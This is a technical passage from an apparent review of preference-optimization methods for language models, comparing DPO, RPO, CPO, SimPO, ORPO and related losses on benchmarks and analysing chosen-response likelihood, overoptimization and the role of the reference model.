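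SimPO performs well on fixed data sets, so the online result does not apply directly to CPO. But that result is no evidence that CPO's preference term keeps the policy near the data. If any part of the CPO loss does, it is probably the supervised term.

### RPO against DPO

Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two models of about 7 billion parameters. The first was a version of Mistral 7B that had supervised training on dialogues generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They trained it for one epoch on UltraFeedback. The second was a version of Gemma 7B already trained on about 10,000 examples. They trained it for two epochs on a mixture of about 7,000 preference pairs. They used the same settings for DPO and RPO, apart from the supervised term.

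| Model and measure | Starting model | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MT-Bench | 5.09 | 7.28 | 7.38 |
| Mistral, AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 7.19% | 21.15% | 23.28% |
| Mistral, AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | 4.69% | 17.27% | 21.01% |
| Gemma, MT-Bench | 7.27 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| Gemma, AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 8.35% | 15.36% | 15.51% |
| Gemma, AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | 4.61% | 13.69% | 13.85% |

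RPO scored higher than DPO on every measure, but most of the differences are small. For Mistral, RPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2.0 shrinks from 3.7 to 2.1 points after correcting for length, so some of it probably comes from longer answers. The officially released Zephyr β, a DPO model with the same starting point and data set, has a length-controlled win rate of 13.20%, 8 points below the DPO model in the table. This suggests that details of training and evaluation can matter more than the supervised term.

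GPT-4 also compared answers to 150 held-out prompts from each preference data set. RPO beat DPO in 56.0% of cases with Mistral and 54.0% with Gemma. At this sample size the standard error is about 4 points, so either lead could be due to chance.

The benchmark prompts differ from the training prompts, and Liu and colleagues extend their theorem to cover this. The error bound grows with the largest ratio between a prompt's frequency in the test and its frequency in training. They argue that this ratio is moderate by embedding the prompts as 1,536-dimensional vectors and showing that the two sets overlap along the two main axes of variation. This overlap is weak evidence, because the prompts could still differ along the other dimensions.

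Results on mathematics, science questions and programming are somewhat stronger. They come from the Gemma model, with a supervised loss averaged over tokens.

| Test | Starting model | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.4% | 45.3% | 49.9% |
| ARC Easy (science questions) | 75.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |
| ARC Challenge | 45.8% | 50.0% | 49.8% |
| MBPP (Python programming) | 50.3% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
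| MBPP Plus | 44.2% | 43.9% | 46.3% |

RPO's 4.6-point lead over DPO on GSM8K is harder to attribute to chance, since the test has more than 1,300 problems. RPO raised the starting model's score on that test, while DPO left it unchanged. The two methods did equally well on ARC Challenge and the standard version of MBPP.

The supervised term in these experiments had little weight. Liu and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.005. Both terms in their formula contain beta, so the supervised pull on the chosen response starts at 1% of the preference pull and reaches 10% at a margin of about 2.9. If their code instead applied 0.005 as the whole weight, the two pulls would be much closer in size, because they appear to have used betas of only 0.01 and 0.05. For the mathematics and programming tests, the weight was 0.2 on the averaged loss, which is equivalent to 0.001 on the summed loss for a 200-token response.

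Liu and colleagues treat the higher log-probability of the chosen responses under RPO as a sign of less overoptimization. But the supervised term raises this log-probability by construction, whether or not the policy would otherwise have drifted to bad responses. A more direct test would track response quality over a long training run and check whether RPO prevents a decline. Liu and colleagues trained for only one or two epochs and scored only the final models, so their experiments don't test this.

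### Preference data from other models

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) measured quality over several epochs by comparing four models of 7 to 34 billion parameters with their starting models on AlpacaEval 2. Under DPO, the win rate rose for a few epochs and then dropped significantly. Stopping at the best evaluation loss did not select the best checkpoint. Overoptimization is therefore a problem for DPO at ordinary training lengths.

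Their main objection to RPO and $\chi$PO is that both theories require knowing the distribution that produced the responses, or a policy close to it. The responses in UltraFeedback, the data set that Liu and colleagues used, come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, whose probabilities OpenAI does not release. The guarantees therefore do not apply to that data set.

This objection applies more clearly to $\chi$PO, which divides by the reference model's probabilities as a stand-in for those of the data source. RPO's supervised term needs only samples from the baseline, and the chosen responses provide them. Data from a source other than the reference model can still hurt RPO through the KL part of its bound, which is large if good responses differ greatly from the reference model's.

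Barla and colleagues propose PEPO (Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization), which needs no such knowledge. It splits the preference data into parts, trains a small DPO adapter on each, and combines the policies by taking the lowest probability that any of them gives a response, after a correction for each prompt. A response that only one policy makes likely, perhaps because of a quirk in that policy's share of the data, therefore stays unlikely. The guarantee covers only problems with a finite table of prompts and responses and no generalization between them.

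They also compare how much data each method needs as coverage worsens. They report that the requirement grows with the fourth power of the coverage coefficient for DPO+NLL, with the square for $\chi$PO when the best setting is unknown, and linearly for PEPO. The fourth power seems too high for DPO+NLL. If the baseline is the distribution behind the data, Liu and colleagues' $C$ is at most the square root of the coefficient that Barla and colleagues use (by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality). The requirement for DPO+NLL then grows with the square, as for $\chi$PO, which agrees with a footnote in the PEPO paper.

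The next table gives their win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, after training on UltraFeedback, with each method at its best epoch.

| Starting model | DPO+NLL | $\chi$PO | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 69.7% | 70.7% | 76.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 72.4% | 82.8% | 87.2% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so PEPO's lead is clear. Barla and colleagues attribute it to the other methods losing their guarantees, but $\chi$PO lost its guarantee too and still beat DPO+NLL by 10 points with Mistral. PEPO also uses several models to generate each answer, which may help for reasons unrelated to overoptimization. Barla and colleagues report that PEPO's lead narrows in a synthetic problem where the data come from the reference model, as their explanation predicts. However, that problem involves no language model.

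These results weaken the case that the supervised term helps mainly by preventing overoptimization. If it did, it should have done well in a setting where DPO visibly overoptimizes, but another regularizer matched it on one model and did much better on the other. A different weight on the supervised term might have changed the ranking, however, because DPO+NLL is so sensitive to that weight.

### Regularization or better examples

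Imitation might also help for the simpler reason that chosen responses often come from a stronger model, so the supervised term may teach the policy better answers through distillation. GPT-4 wrote some of the responses in UltraFeedback, while the Mistral model in the RPO experiments had previously learned from GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 also wrote a large share of the chosen translations in CPO's original data. DPO trains on the same responses but learns only from how they differ from the rejected ones, whereas the supervised term also teaches what the two have in common.

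Imitating the initial model's own responses, which RPO's theory also allows, would separate the effect of regularization from that of distillation. The error bound depends on the baseline's coverage but not its quality, so a benefit from regularization should remain. A benefit from distillation should largely disappear, since a model has little to learn from its own earlier answers. Liu and colleagues mention this option but tested only imitation of the chosen responses. They also did not report supervised training on the chosen responses alone, which would have shown how much imitation achieves without the preference term.

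Results are mixed when models are trained on pairs of their own outputs. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, the supervised term prevented the fall in refusal rates. Distillation cannot explain this benefit, because no stronger model supplied the answers. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the term lowered the win rate. Pairs from the model itself suit the theory well, because the reference model then matches the source of the data. But the danger of overoptimization may also be smaller with such pairs, in which case the supervised term would prevent little harm while still limiting improvement.

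In the CPO experiments, supervised training alone came close to CPO on translation into English, so imitating better translations can account for much of the gain there. It cannot account for the gain on translation out of English. In the X-ALMA results, CPO did worse than supervised training alone, which shows that a supervised term on responses from an outside source does not guarantee improvement.

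How much the model can learn from the supervised term also depends on the term's weight. Distillation plausibly explains much of the gain in CPO as printed and in ORPO with a small $\lambda$, where the supervised term dominates the gradient. This explanation is less plausible for RPO if the supervised pull really starts at 1% of the preference pull, although a term that weak cannot regularize much early in training either.

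Strong chosen responses can also undermine the coverage condition. When the chosen responses are the baseline, the condition requires the data to compare a good policy's answers with other answers as good as the chosen ones. Liu and colleagues argue that this holds when the two responses in a pair are similar enough in quality that either could have won. If GPT-4 wrote every chosen response and a much weaker model every rejected one, the data would contain no comparison between two good answers. RPO's theory would then give the least support for using the supervised term as a regularizer, even though the model could learn the most from that term.

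## Does the gain come from keeping the chosen response likely?

Testing whether keeping the chosen response likely improves the model's answers requires measuring both that likelihood and the quality of the answers. Experiments that measure both get different results on different tasks.

### Reasoning problems with one right answer

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on problems whose answers a program can check. For each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, the model wrote 30 solutions, each with a chain of reasoning and a final answer. Solutions with the right answer became chosen responses and solutions with a wrong answer became rejected ones, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. They trained the model on these pairs with DPO+NLL, then repeated the procedure with the new model. (They call the method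 Iterative RPO. It shares its loss with the RPO of Liu and colleagues, but not the derivation.)

In the first round they also trained models on the same data with plain DPO and with supervised training alone. They did the same for MATH, a set of competition problems, and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The table gives the accuracy on each test.

| Test | Starting model | SFT on chosen | DPO | SFT, then DPO | DPO+NLL |
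|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6% | 65.2% | 61.8% | 60.3% | 73.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 79.8% | 82.8% | 83.5% | 84.8% |
| MATH | 12.5% | 16.8% | 12.4% | 10.5% | 17.7% |

On GSM8K, the log-probability of the chosen solutions fell under plain DPO, especially when DPO followed supervised training, and rose when the loss included the supervised term. The gap between chosen and rejected solutions widened in every run, so the preference term was always working, yet DPO+NLL scored 11.3 points higher than DPO. Distillation from a stronger source can't explain much of that difference, because the model wrote most of the chosen solutions itself. Supervised training on human-written solutions alone reached only 63.5%.

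The most informative runs apply DPO after supervised training. On GSM8K, each method helps on its own, but applying DPO after supervised training ends 4.9 points below supervised training alone. On MATH, the sequence ends below the starting model. DPO+NLL, which uses both losses at once, avoids this. Its gain is at least as large as the sum of the separate gains from supervised training and DPO (17.5 points against 15.8 on GSM8K, 7.0 against 7.0 on ARC-Challenge, 5.2 against 4.2 on MATH). Plain DPO thus seems to undo part of what the model learned from supervised training on the two mathematics tests, and a supervised term inside the loss prevents it.

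ARC-Challenge and MATH fit the explanation less well in another respect, because the log-probability of the chosen solutions rose slightly under plain DPO. If the supervised term helped only by preventing a fall, it should have added nothing on these tests. Adding it gave a 2.0-point lead over DPO on ARC-Challenge, which could be chance on a test of 1,172 questions, but the 5.3-point lead on the 5,000 problems of MATH could not be. Supervised training alone reached 16.8% on MATH, so imitating correct solutions explains most of that gain without likelihood displacement.

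The supervised term did all this with a modest weight. Pang and colleagues averaged it over tokens and set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.1, so for a 200-token solution it initially pushes the chosen response up a tenth as strongly as the preference term does. In the earlier worked example with entangled gradients, such a weight only slowed the fall in the chosen response's likelihood, but here it turned a fall into a rise, perhaps because the gradients of the model's own right and wrong solutions conflict less than those in the example. Pang and colleagues caution that the term may not be necessary when the pairs come from other models, and that they don't know how the method would do on instructions with no clear best answer.

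### A contrary result in mathematics

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports the opposite effect on the same kind of problem. Gemma-1.1-it-7B received three epochs of supervised training, then three rounds of a multi-turn version of DPO. Adding the supervised term to the DPO rounds worsened performance. The paper attributes this to a collapse of the model's distribution, in which its solutions become increasingly similar.

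Its other experiments suggest why that would matter. The model scored 83.9% on GSM8K and 51.2% on MATH with 30 sampled solutions per problem, but 82.0% and 49.2% with only six. Sampling from the current model alone, instead of from a mixture of models, gave 83.1% and 49.5%. The differences are small, but scores were higher with more varied training data in each comparison, and a model that concentrates on its chosen solutions supplies less variety for the next round.

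Collapse isn't inevitable, since the model that Pang and colleagues trained with the supervised term kept improving on GSM8K, reaching 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% in the next three rounds. However, they raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 for the last two rounds, hoping to get enough wrong solutions to form pairs. On ARC-Challenge, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 5,000 in the third because the model gave too few wrong answers.

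The starting points probably matter too. Llama-2-70B-Chat had no extra supervised training on these problems, and imitation alone raised its GSM8K score by almost ten points. Gemma had already been through three epochs of supervised training, so it may have had little left to learn by imitation, and the supervised term may only have reduced its variety. If so, the term's effect depends on what the model has already learned as well as on the type of problem.

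### Pairs of two refusals

In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding a supervised term prevented the drop in refusal rates that plain DPO caused, but filtering out pairs with high CHES scores worked better.

Filtering keeps the reference model and adds no imitation loss, so its benefit can't come from removing the reference model or from regularization by an imitation loss. It does remove the pairs that cause the most displacement, but the remaining pairs also mostly contain one refusal and one compliant answer, so the label usually marks the difference that the experiment is meant to teach. This clearer signal alone might explain the improvement.

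Two further results make displacement the better explanation for the original drop in refusal rates. Razin and colleagues trained the models only on pairs of refusals, so every chosen response was a refusal. The chosen refusals still lost probability, and refusal rates fell as they had on the full data. The results were also similar when they picked the preferred refusal at random instead of using the main experiment's reward model, which might have favoured softer refusals.

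It is less certain that filtering is generally better than a supervised term. Razin and colleagues tried weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for the term and kept the one that gave the highest refusal rate on the training prompts. For Llama this was 0.1, but for Gemma-2B-IT it was 1, the largest they tried, so a larger weight might have worked better. The same happened with IPO, where both models did best at the largest weight, 1,000.

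The size of the drop may also reflect the training settings. The learning rate for each data set was the largest of five at which training still reduced the loss. For the models' own responses, this was $5\times10^{-6}$, about seven times the rate that Pang and colleagues used, although the models and optimizers differed. Training on the human-labelled responses, where DPO caused no displacement, used a rate five times lower, which may have contributed to the better result. The filtered pairs had the same rate as the full set, so that comparison is fair. The experiment measured only refusals of unsafe prompts, so a model that refused every request would have scored perfectly.

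### Likelihood and quality on open-ended prompts

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison of likelihood and quality, in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained versions of Cohere's Command R with 7 and 35 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on a private set of more than 100,000 pairs. They used DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, each with six settings, and evaluated the models throughout training. They measured likelihood as the average log-probability per token of held-out chosen responses. To measure quality, they had each model answer 433 varied prompts and used a reward model to estimate the probability that its answer would beat one from GPT-3.5 Turbo or another model.

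Models that gave the chosen responses a higher likelihood did not reliably produce better answers, and neither did models with a wider gap in likelihood between chosen and rejected responses. The best models gave the chosen responses a likelihood in the middle of the range. A curve that rises and then falls fitted the data better than a straight line, and its typical error was 24% smaller for the 7B model and 26% smaller for the 35B model. A curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, but this reduction is large, equivalent to removing more than 40% of the variance that the straight line left unexplained. Answer length was not correlated with chosen likelihood, so it is unlikely to explain the pattern.

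This is still a correlation. Under DPO the chosen likelihood tends to fall during training, so it also indicates how far a model's training has progressed. Too little training followed by too much would produce the same curve, even if the chosen likelihood had no effect on quality.

Shi and colleagues came closer to showing cause and effect by adding the supervised term to DPO, with four weights at each of three values of beta. Answer quality hardly changed when the term had little effect on the likelihood of the chosen response, and it could get worse when the term raised that likelihood too far. This suggests that the term works by controlling likelihood, as the preservation explanation holds, but that a higher likelihood is not always better. The cases with little effect are weak evidence for this explanation, because a term too weak to change the likelihood of its own training target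 is unlikely to change anything else.

They attribute the peak to output diversity. Within each loss, models that gave the chosen responses lower likelihood used more varied wording across prompts, and early in training this variety was correlated with better answers. But on the factual question sets NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA, models that gave the chosen responses higher likelihood recalled more facts. This result came from a word-overlap score, which could have penalized correct answers for their phrasing, but using GPT-4o as a judge showed a similar trend.

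Shi and colleagues interpret the better recall as memorization. But they measured the likelihood of chosen responses in the preference data, not of answers to the factual questions. A high likelihood may only mean that training changed the model less and so damaged less of what it knew. In that case, the result supports regularization as much as it supports keeping the chosen response likely.

### What a likelier chosen response costs

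Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, raise the chosen likelihood without a supervised term. They multiply the rejected response's log-ratio in the DPO margin by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$m_S=\beta\big[u-f\,v\big]$$

$u$ and $v$ are the log-ratios of policy to reference probability for the chosen and rejected responses. The factor has the same role as $\tau$ in ARPO, the successor to CPO, but does not vary between pairs.

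In the earlier example of entangled gradients, with squared norms of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, one DPO step changes the chosen log-probability by −1 and the rejected one by −4, so the gap grows by 3. With $f=0.8$ and the same pair weight, the chosen log-probability stays the same and the rejected one falls by 2.2, so the gap grows by only 2.2. With $f=0.5$, the chosen log-probability rises by 1.5 and the rejected one by 0.5, so the gap grows by 1.

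Yang and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds when the two gradients point in similar enough directions, but not so similar that shrinking the push on the rejected response would widen the gap. On UltraFeedback, with a supervised Llama 3 8B, the gradients' inner product was positive for 71.4% of pairs. A smaller $f$ helps the chosen response in those pairs, but it slows the growth of the gap in 81.7% of all pairs.

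Even a factor close to 1 has a large effect over a full training run. If both log-ratios fall by $t$, the DPO margin doesn't change, but the new margin shrinks by $\beta(1-f)t$, which raises the loss. With $f=0.95$ and $\beta=0.1$, a joint fall of 200 units lowers the margin by 1. When $f$ is above 1, the sign reverses, and making both responses less likely reduces the loss, however unlikely they already are. This would explain why a model trained with $f=1.05$ soon produced unreadable text.

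With $f=0.95$, the perplexity of held-out chosen responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 under DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the length-averaged likelihood, so the average token had a probability of about 0.22 instead of 0.05. If likelihood determined quality, a difference this large should be easy to see in the answers. The table gives MT-Bench scores, judged by GPT-4o, after training on UltraFeedback.

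| Factor $f$ | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |

With the factor at 0.95, neither model scored higher than with DPO. At 0.5, where the chosen responses are most likely, both scored clearly lower than with DPO, though still higher than the supervised models they started from (5.64 and 5.88). Llama scored higher than with DPO at 0.8 and 0.9, but its scores at 0.9 and 0.95 differ by more than its largest lead over DPO, so that lead could be noise. Yang and colleagues also varied the factor during training. Some of these runs beat DPO, and the highest score was 7.04 with Qwen, but that was the best of 16 variants.

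They report a clearer advantage when answers were compared directly, with a Llama 3.3 judge preferring their method to DPO when $f$ was near 1. The judge saw the chosen response from the data set and had to consider how close each answer was to it, as well as general quality. Their method makes the policy imitate those responses more closely, so this test favored it whether or not its answers were better.

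### Discarding difficult pairs or keeping them

CHES filtering worked for refusals, but it discarded up to 95% of the data. Razin and colleagues leave open whether it helps with general instruction following. They note that DPO has often improved models on such tasks, which suggests to them that displacement there is often harmless and needs no remedy.

Some papers from 2026 argue for keeping the difficult pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) introduces MixDPO, which orders training examples by difficulty (curriculum learning). With Llama-3-8B trained on UltraFeedback, MixDPO consistently outperformed DPOP and DPO+NLL. This suggests that protecting the chosen response wasn't the main thing that mattered on this data set, since DPOP and DPO+NLL are built to do that. It doesn't show that the protection was useless, because MixDPO may limit displacement in its own way.

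*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* argues that a pair of similar responses can carry useful information even when it is unsuitable for a DPO loss. The method tries small changes to the model and counts a change as favourable only if it makes the pair's chosen response more likely and its rejected response less likely.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the loss but adds a term that conserves the total probability of the two responses in a pair. Any probability the rejected response loses then goes to the chosen one rather than to an unlabelled response. The term improved the trade-off between the quality of generated text and benchmark performance for both DPO and SimPO. Unlike a supervised term, it doesn't push the policy to keep raising the chosen response's probability once the rejected response's probability has stopped falling. The paper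 also sets out to explain why DPO and SimPO improve generated text despite displacement, so it doesn't treat every fall in the chosen response's probability as harmful.

### When a fall does harm

These experiments suggest that keeping the chosen response likely matters for problems with one correct answer, for nearly identical pairs and for refusals, and that a fall in its likelihood is harmless for open-ended questions. That division is roughly right, but two of its categories need correcting.

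When the chosen and rejected responses are nearly identical, the chosen response's probability is more likely to fall, but the fall isn't necessarily harmful. Yang and colleagues found a pair in UltraFeedback in which both responses are the single word "Female." The two gradients are equal, so the pair has no effect on DPO training. Another pair, "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and "Dan got coke out of the cooler", differs only in a description of the character and an article. The chosen response could lose probability to other wordings of the same fact, which would be harmless. Two solutions to an equation that differ in one digit are just as similar, but the lost probability could go to wrong answers.

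A fall in the chosen response's likelihood is safest when there are good alternatives that don't share the features DPO is pushing down. Having many good alternatives isn't enough. For example, a model can refuse a request in countless ways, yet training on pairs of refusals made it comply more often, because pushing down one refusal also made similar ones less likely.

The same argument applies to problems with one correct answer, where many chains of reasoning can lead to that answer. On GSM8K, plain DPO raised accuracy from 55.6% to 61.8% while the chosen solutions lost probability, so some of that probability must have gone to other correct solutions, or the wrong ones must have lost even more. Adding the supervised term raised accuracy further. Accuracy depends on the total probability of all correct solutions, which the likelihood of the few in the data set only roughly indicates.

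The experiments by Shi and colleagues are the best test of the division because they measured both kinds of task on the same models. As the division predicts, factual recall improved as the chosen responses became more likely, while the quality of answers to varied prompts peaked at an intermediate likelihood. ORPO's results with different weights also fit the division. The model whose chosen responses became less likely did worse in mathematics and better in role-play, though this was measured on few questions. The clearest exception is *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, where the supervised term made results worse.

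Even on open-ended prompts, a fall in the chosen response's probability is harmless only up to a point. Shi and colleagues looked for signs of that point in the ten most likely next tokens. Under DPO and IPO, the entropy of these tokens first rose, as probability spread from the chosen response's tokens to plausible alternatives. It later fell, because other tokens had become more likely than the chosen response's and the model had begun to concentrate probability on them. Answer quality often started to decline at about the same time. With the hinge loss, the entropy kept rising and the ten tokens together lost probability, which made the output more random. Shi and colleagues suggest stopping training when such signs appear, or adjusting the weight of the supervised term during training instead of fixing it in advance.

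## Does the gain come from removing the reference model or the separate stage?

CPO adds a supervised term to DPO and drops the reference model. Xu and colleagues also trained ALMA-13B-LoRA with DPO+NLL on the same translation pairs, which makes it possible to separate the effects of the two changes. The table gives averages over five languages on the two metrics also used to select the training pairs.

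| Training | XCOMET, into English | XCOMET, out of English | KIWI-XXL, into English | KIWI-XXL, out of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 86.74 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 82.66 |
| SFT on chosen translations | 88.40 | 92.54 | 81.99 | 82.42 |
| DPO | 86.58 | 92.25 | 81.36 | 82.07 |
| DPO+NLL | 89.05 | 93.53 | 82.42 | 84.74 |
| CPO | 89.11 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 85.74 |

When translating into English, adding the supervised term to DPO raised XCOMET by 2.47 points, and then removing the reference model added another 0.06. When translating out of English, the same two steps added 1.28 and 0.52 points. The supervised term therefore accounts for about 98% of CPO's lead over DPO into English and about 71% out of English.

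A difference of 1.24 points corresponds to 80% agreement with human rankings. Adding the supervised term improves scores by more than that everywhere except on KIWI-XXL for translation into English, where it adds 1.06 points. Dropping the reference model never has an effect that large. Its largest effect, 1.00 point on KIWI-XXL for translation out of English, corresponds to about 75% agreement, and its effect of 0.06 points on XCOMET for translation into English corresponds to little more than 50%.

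CPO's preference term alone did worse than its full loss, so dropping the reference model isn't enough by itself. DPO+NLL, which keeps the reference model, beat imitation alone by 0.65 XCOMET points when translating into English and 0.99 when translating out of English. CPO also beat imitation alone, so adding a preference term helped with or without a reference model.

The small remaining difference between DPO+NLL and CPO could have other causes. Xu and colleagues kept beta at DPO's default of 0.1, which has a different effect in each loss because the two losses weight pairs differently. Tuning beta could easily move either score by half a point.

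### What a reference model costs

The doubling of computation that Xu and colleagues attribute to the reference model applies only to the forward pass. A training step also includes a backward pass, which involves only the policy and takes roughly twice as much computation as the policy's forward pass. If a forward pass takes one unit of computation, a step takes three units without a reference model and four with one. Dropping the reference model should therefore save about a quarter of the computation.

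Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found that SimPO, their reference-free loss, cut run time by about 20% and peak memory per GPU by about 10% compared with an ordinary implementation of DPO, when training Llama 3 8B on eight H100 GPUs. The memory saving is small because a frozen model needs less memory than one in training. In a common set-up, a trained parameter takes about 16 bytes for its value, gradient and optimizer state, while a frozen one takes 2. The reference model then accounts for 2 of every 18 bytes, or 11%, before counting the memory for intermediate results.

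*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates that removing the reference model saves 70 to 140 gigabytes of memory for a model with 70 billion parameters. By the same arithmetic, the policy and its optimizer take about 1,120 gigabytes, so a developer who has enough memory to train such a model can often fit the reference model too.

The reference model can take even less extra memory when training changes only a small set of added parameters, as in the CPO experiment. There, the policy and the reference model share 13 billion parameters and differ in 12 million, so a program can keep one copy of the shared parameters and switch between the two small sets of added ones.

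Developers can also avoid holding both models in memory by computing the reference probabilities before training. DPO needs only two numbers from the reference model for each pair, and they don't change. For the roughly 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, that is about 122,000 numbers, or half a megabyte. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that DPO would then need no more memory than their method, but add that computing the probabilities in advance is not standard practice.

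Computing the numbers still takes one forward pass over the data, which adds a third to the computation if training lasts one epoch, as before, but only 11% if it lasts three. A developer who tries 24 combinations of settings from the same starting model can reuse the numbers in every run, which reduces the extra computation to about 1%. If new pairs replace the old ones after each round of training, as in the work of Pang and colleagues on reasoning, the developer has to repeat the forward pass each round.

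### Length normalization in place of a reference model

The CPO experiment compared losses with and without a reference model when both had a supervised term. SimPO has neither. With $\gamma$ for its target margin, and $p_w$ and $p_l$ again for the length-averaged likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{p_w}{p_l}-\gamma\Big)\Big]$$

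Meng and colleagues recommend a beta of 2.0 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5. With a beta of 2 and a $\gamma$ of 1, a pair's weight falls below one half only when the chosen response's average log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by more than 0.5, which makes its length-averaged likelihood at least about 1.65 times as high.

The tests of what each part contributes used two versions of Mistral 7B. The first had supervised training on UltraChat, a set of machine-generated dialogues, and the second was Mistral's own instruction-tuned model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

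| Loss | Reference model | Length normalization | Target margin | Mistral after UltraChat | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | yes | no | no | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO without length normalization | no | no | yes | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| SimPO without target margin | no | yes | no | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO | no | yes | yes | 21.5% | 32.1% |

Apart from the target margin, the loss in the second row is close to DPO without the reference model. It scores 3.2 and 7.7 points below DPO, and the model trained with it wrote long, repetitive text. With length normalization, the reference-free loss beats DPO even without the margin.

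This fits what the reference model does in the DPO loss. A long response has a low total log-probability under both the policy and the reference model, so taking the ratio of the two probabilities removes much of the effect of length. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between response length and average log-probability on held-out data. It was 0.82 for the reference-free model without length normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. So the reference model partly corrects for length, and dividing by length corrects for it more fully.

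CPO's preference term has no such correction, and Meng and colleagues found that its answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's.

### A quarter of a reference model

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a reference model is still useful once the loss corrects for length. They gave it an adjustable share $\alpha$ in the margin. Writing $\Delta_\theta$ for the difference between the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under the policy, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ for the same difference under the reference model, the margin is

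$$m_\alpha=\beta\,\Delta_\theta-\alpha\beta\,\Delta_{\text{ref}}-(1-\alpha)\gamma$$

This objective is length-normalized DPO at $\alpha=1$ and SimPO at $\alpha=0$. Zhao and colleagues interpret $\gamma$ as an imaginary reference policy that prefers every chosen response over the rejected one by the same amount. They think the supervised model can be too cautious a reference, and that mixing it with the imaginary one produces a better one. They cite an analysis by a different Liu and colleagues (2024), who argued that a stronger reference model can improve DPO.

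The next table shows their results with Llama-3-8B-Instruct after three epochs, measured as length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Warm-up is the initial period in which the learning rate rises to its full value.

| Share of the reference model | Warm-up | GPT-4 as judge | Llama-3-70B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (length-normalized DPO) | 10% of training | 44.27% | 61.37% |
| 0.25 | 10% of training | 47.45% | 61.91% |
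| 0.25 | 150 steps | 48.52% | 63.37% |
| 0 (SimPO) | 150 steps | 48.40% | 60.90% |

Reducing the reference model's share to a quarter raised the score by 3.2 points with GPT-4 as the judge and by 0.5 points with Llama. Removing the remaining quarter left the GPT-4 score unchanged and lowered the Llama score by 2.5 points. The standard errors for GPT-4 are about 0.8 points. Reducing the reference model's share may therefore work better than keeping all of it here, but the results don't favour removing it entirely.

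A target margin helped only where the reference model was absent or weak. Adding one to length-normalized DPO lowered the score from 44.27% to 42.77%, and adding one to ordinary DPO barely changed the score, from 41.88% to 41.70%.

In the same series of experiments, adding the supervised term lowered length-normalized DPO's score by 4.4 points. Zhao and colleagues gave that term a weight of 0.1 and set beta to 10. If the supervised loss was averaged over tokens, its pull on the chosen response began at 2% of the preference term's, so such a large drop is surprising. If it was summed, its pull on a 300-token answer began at six times the preference term's, and the drop mainly shows the effect of letting the supervised term dominate.

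If a loss has neither a reference model nor a supervised term, nothing in it explicitly keeps the policy near its starting point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that the model is then freer to drift or collapse, especially in aggressive training. Meng and colleagues found that the KL divergence of the SimPO-trained model from its starting model, measured on held-out chosen responses, stayed fairly small. They credit a low learning rate, varied preference data and the general robustness of large models, but acknowledge that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates.

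With Mistral after UltraChat training, a smaller beta moved the policy further from the starting model and improved its answers. With stronger starting models such as Llama-3-Instruct, a large beta, which keeps the policy closer, sometimes worked better. Meng and colleagues suggest that keeping a policy close to a weak model may help little, which would explain why a reference model can help in one setting and hurt in another.

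### One stage or two

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tested ORPO's single-stage design directly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B from the base model with the full ORPO loss and compared this with one epoch of supervised training followed by one epoch of preference training. Both stages used UltraFeedback, so the two-stage models had no additional data. The single-stage runs lasted one or two epochs, which made the training budgets similar.

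They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Arena-Hard has 500 mostly technical questions, and a judge model compares each answer with one from an earlier version of GPT-4.

| Starting model | Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SFT only | 6.7% | 3.5% |
| Base | ORPO, full loss | 14.8% | 8.4% |
| After SFT | ORPO, full loss | 13.4% | 7.7% |
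| After SFT | ORPO, preference term only | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| After SFT | DPO | 23.4% | 17.5% |

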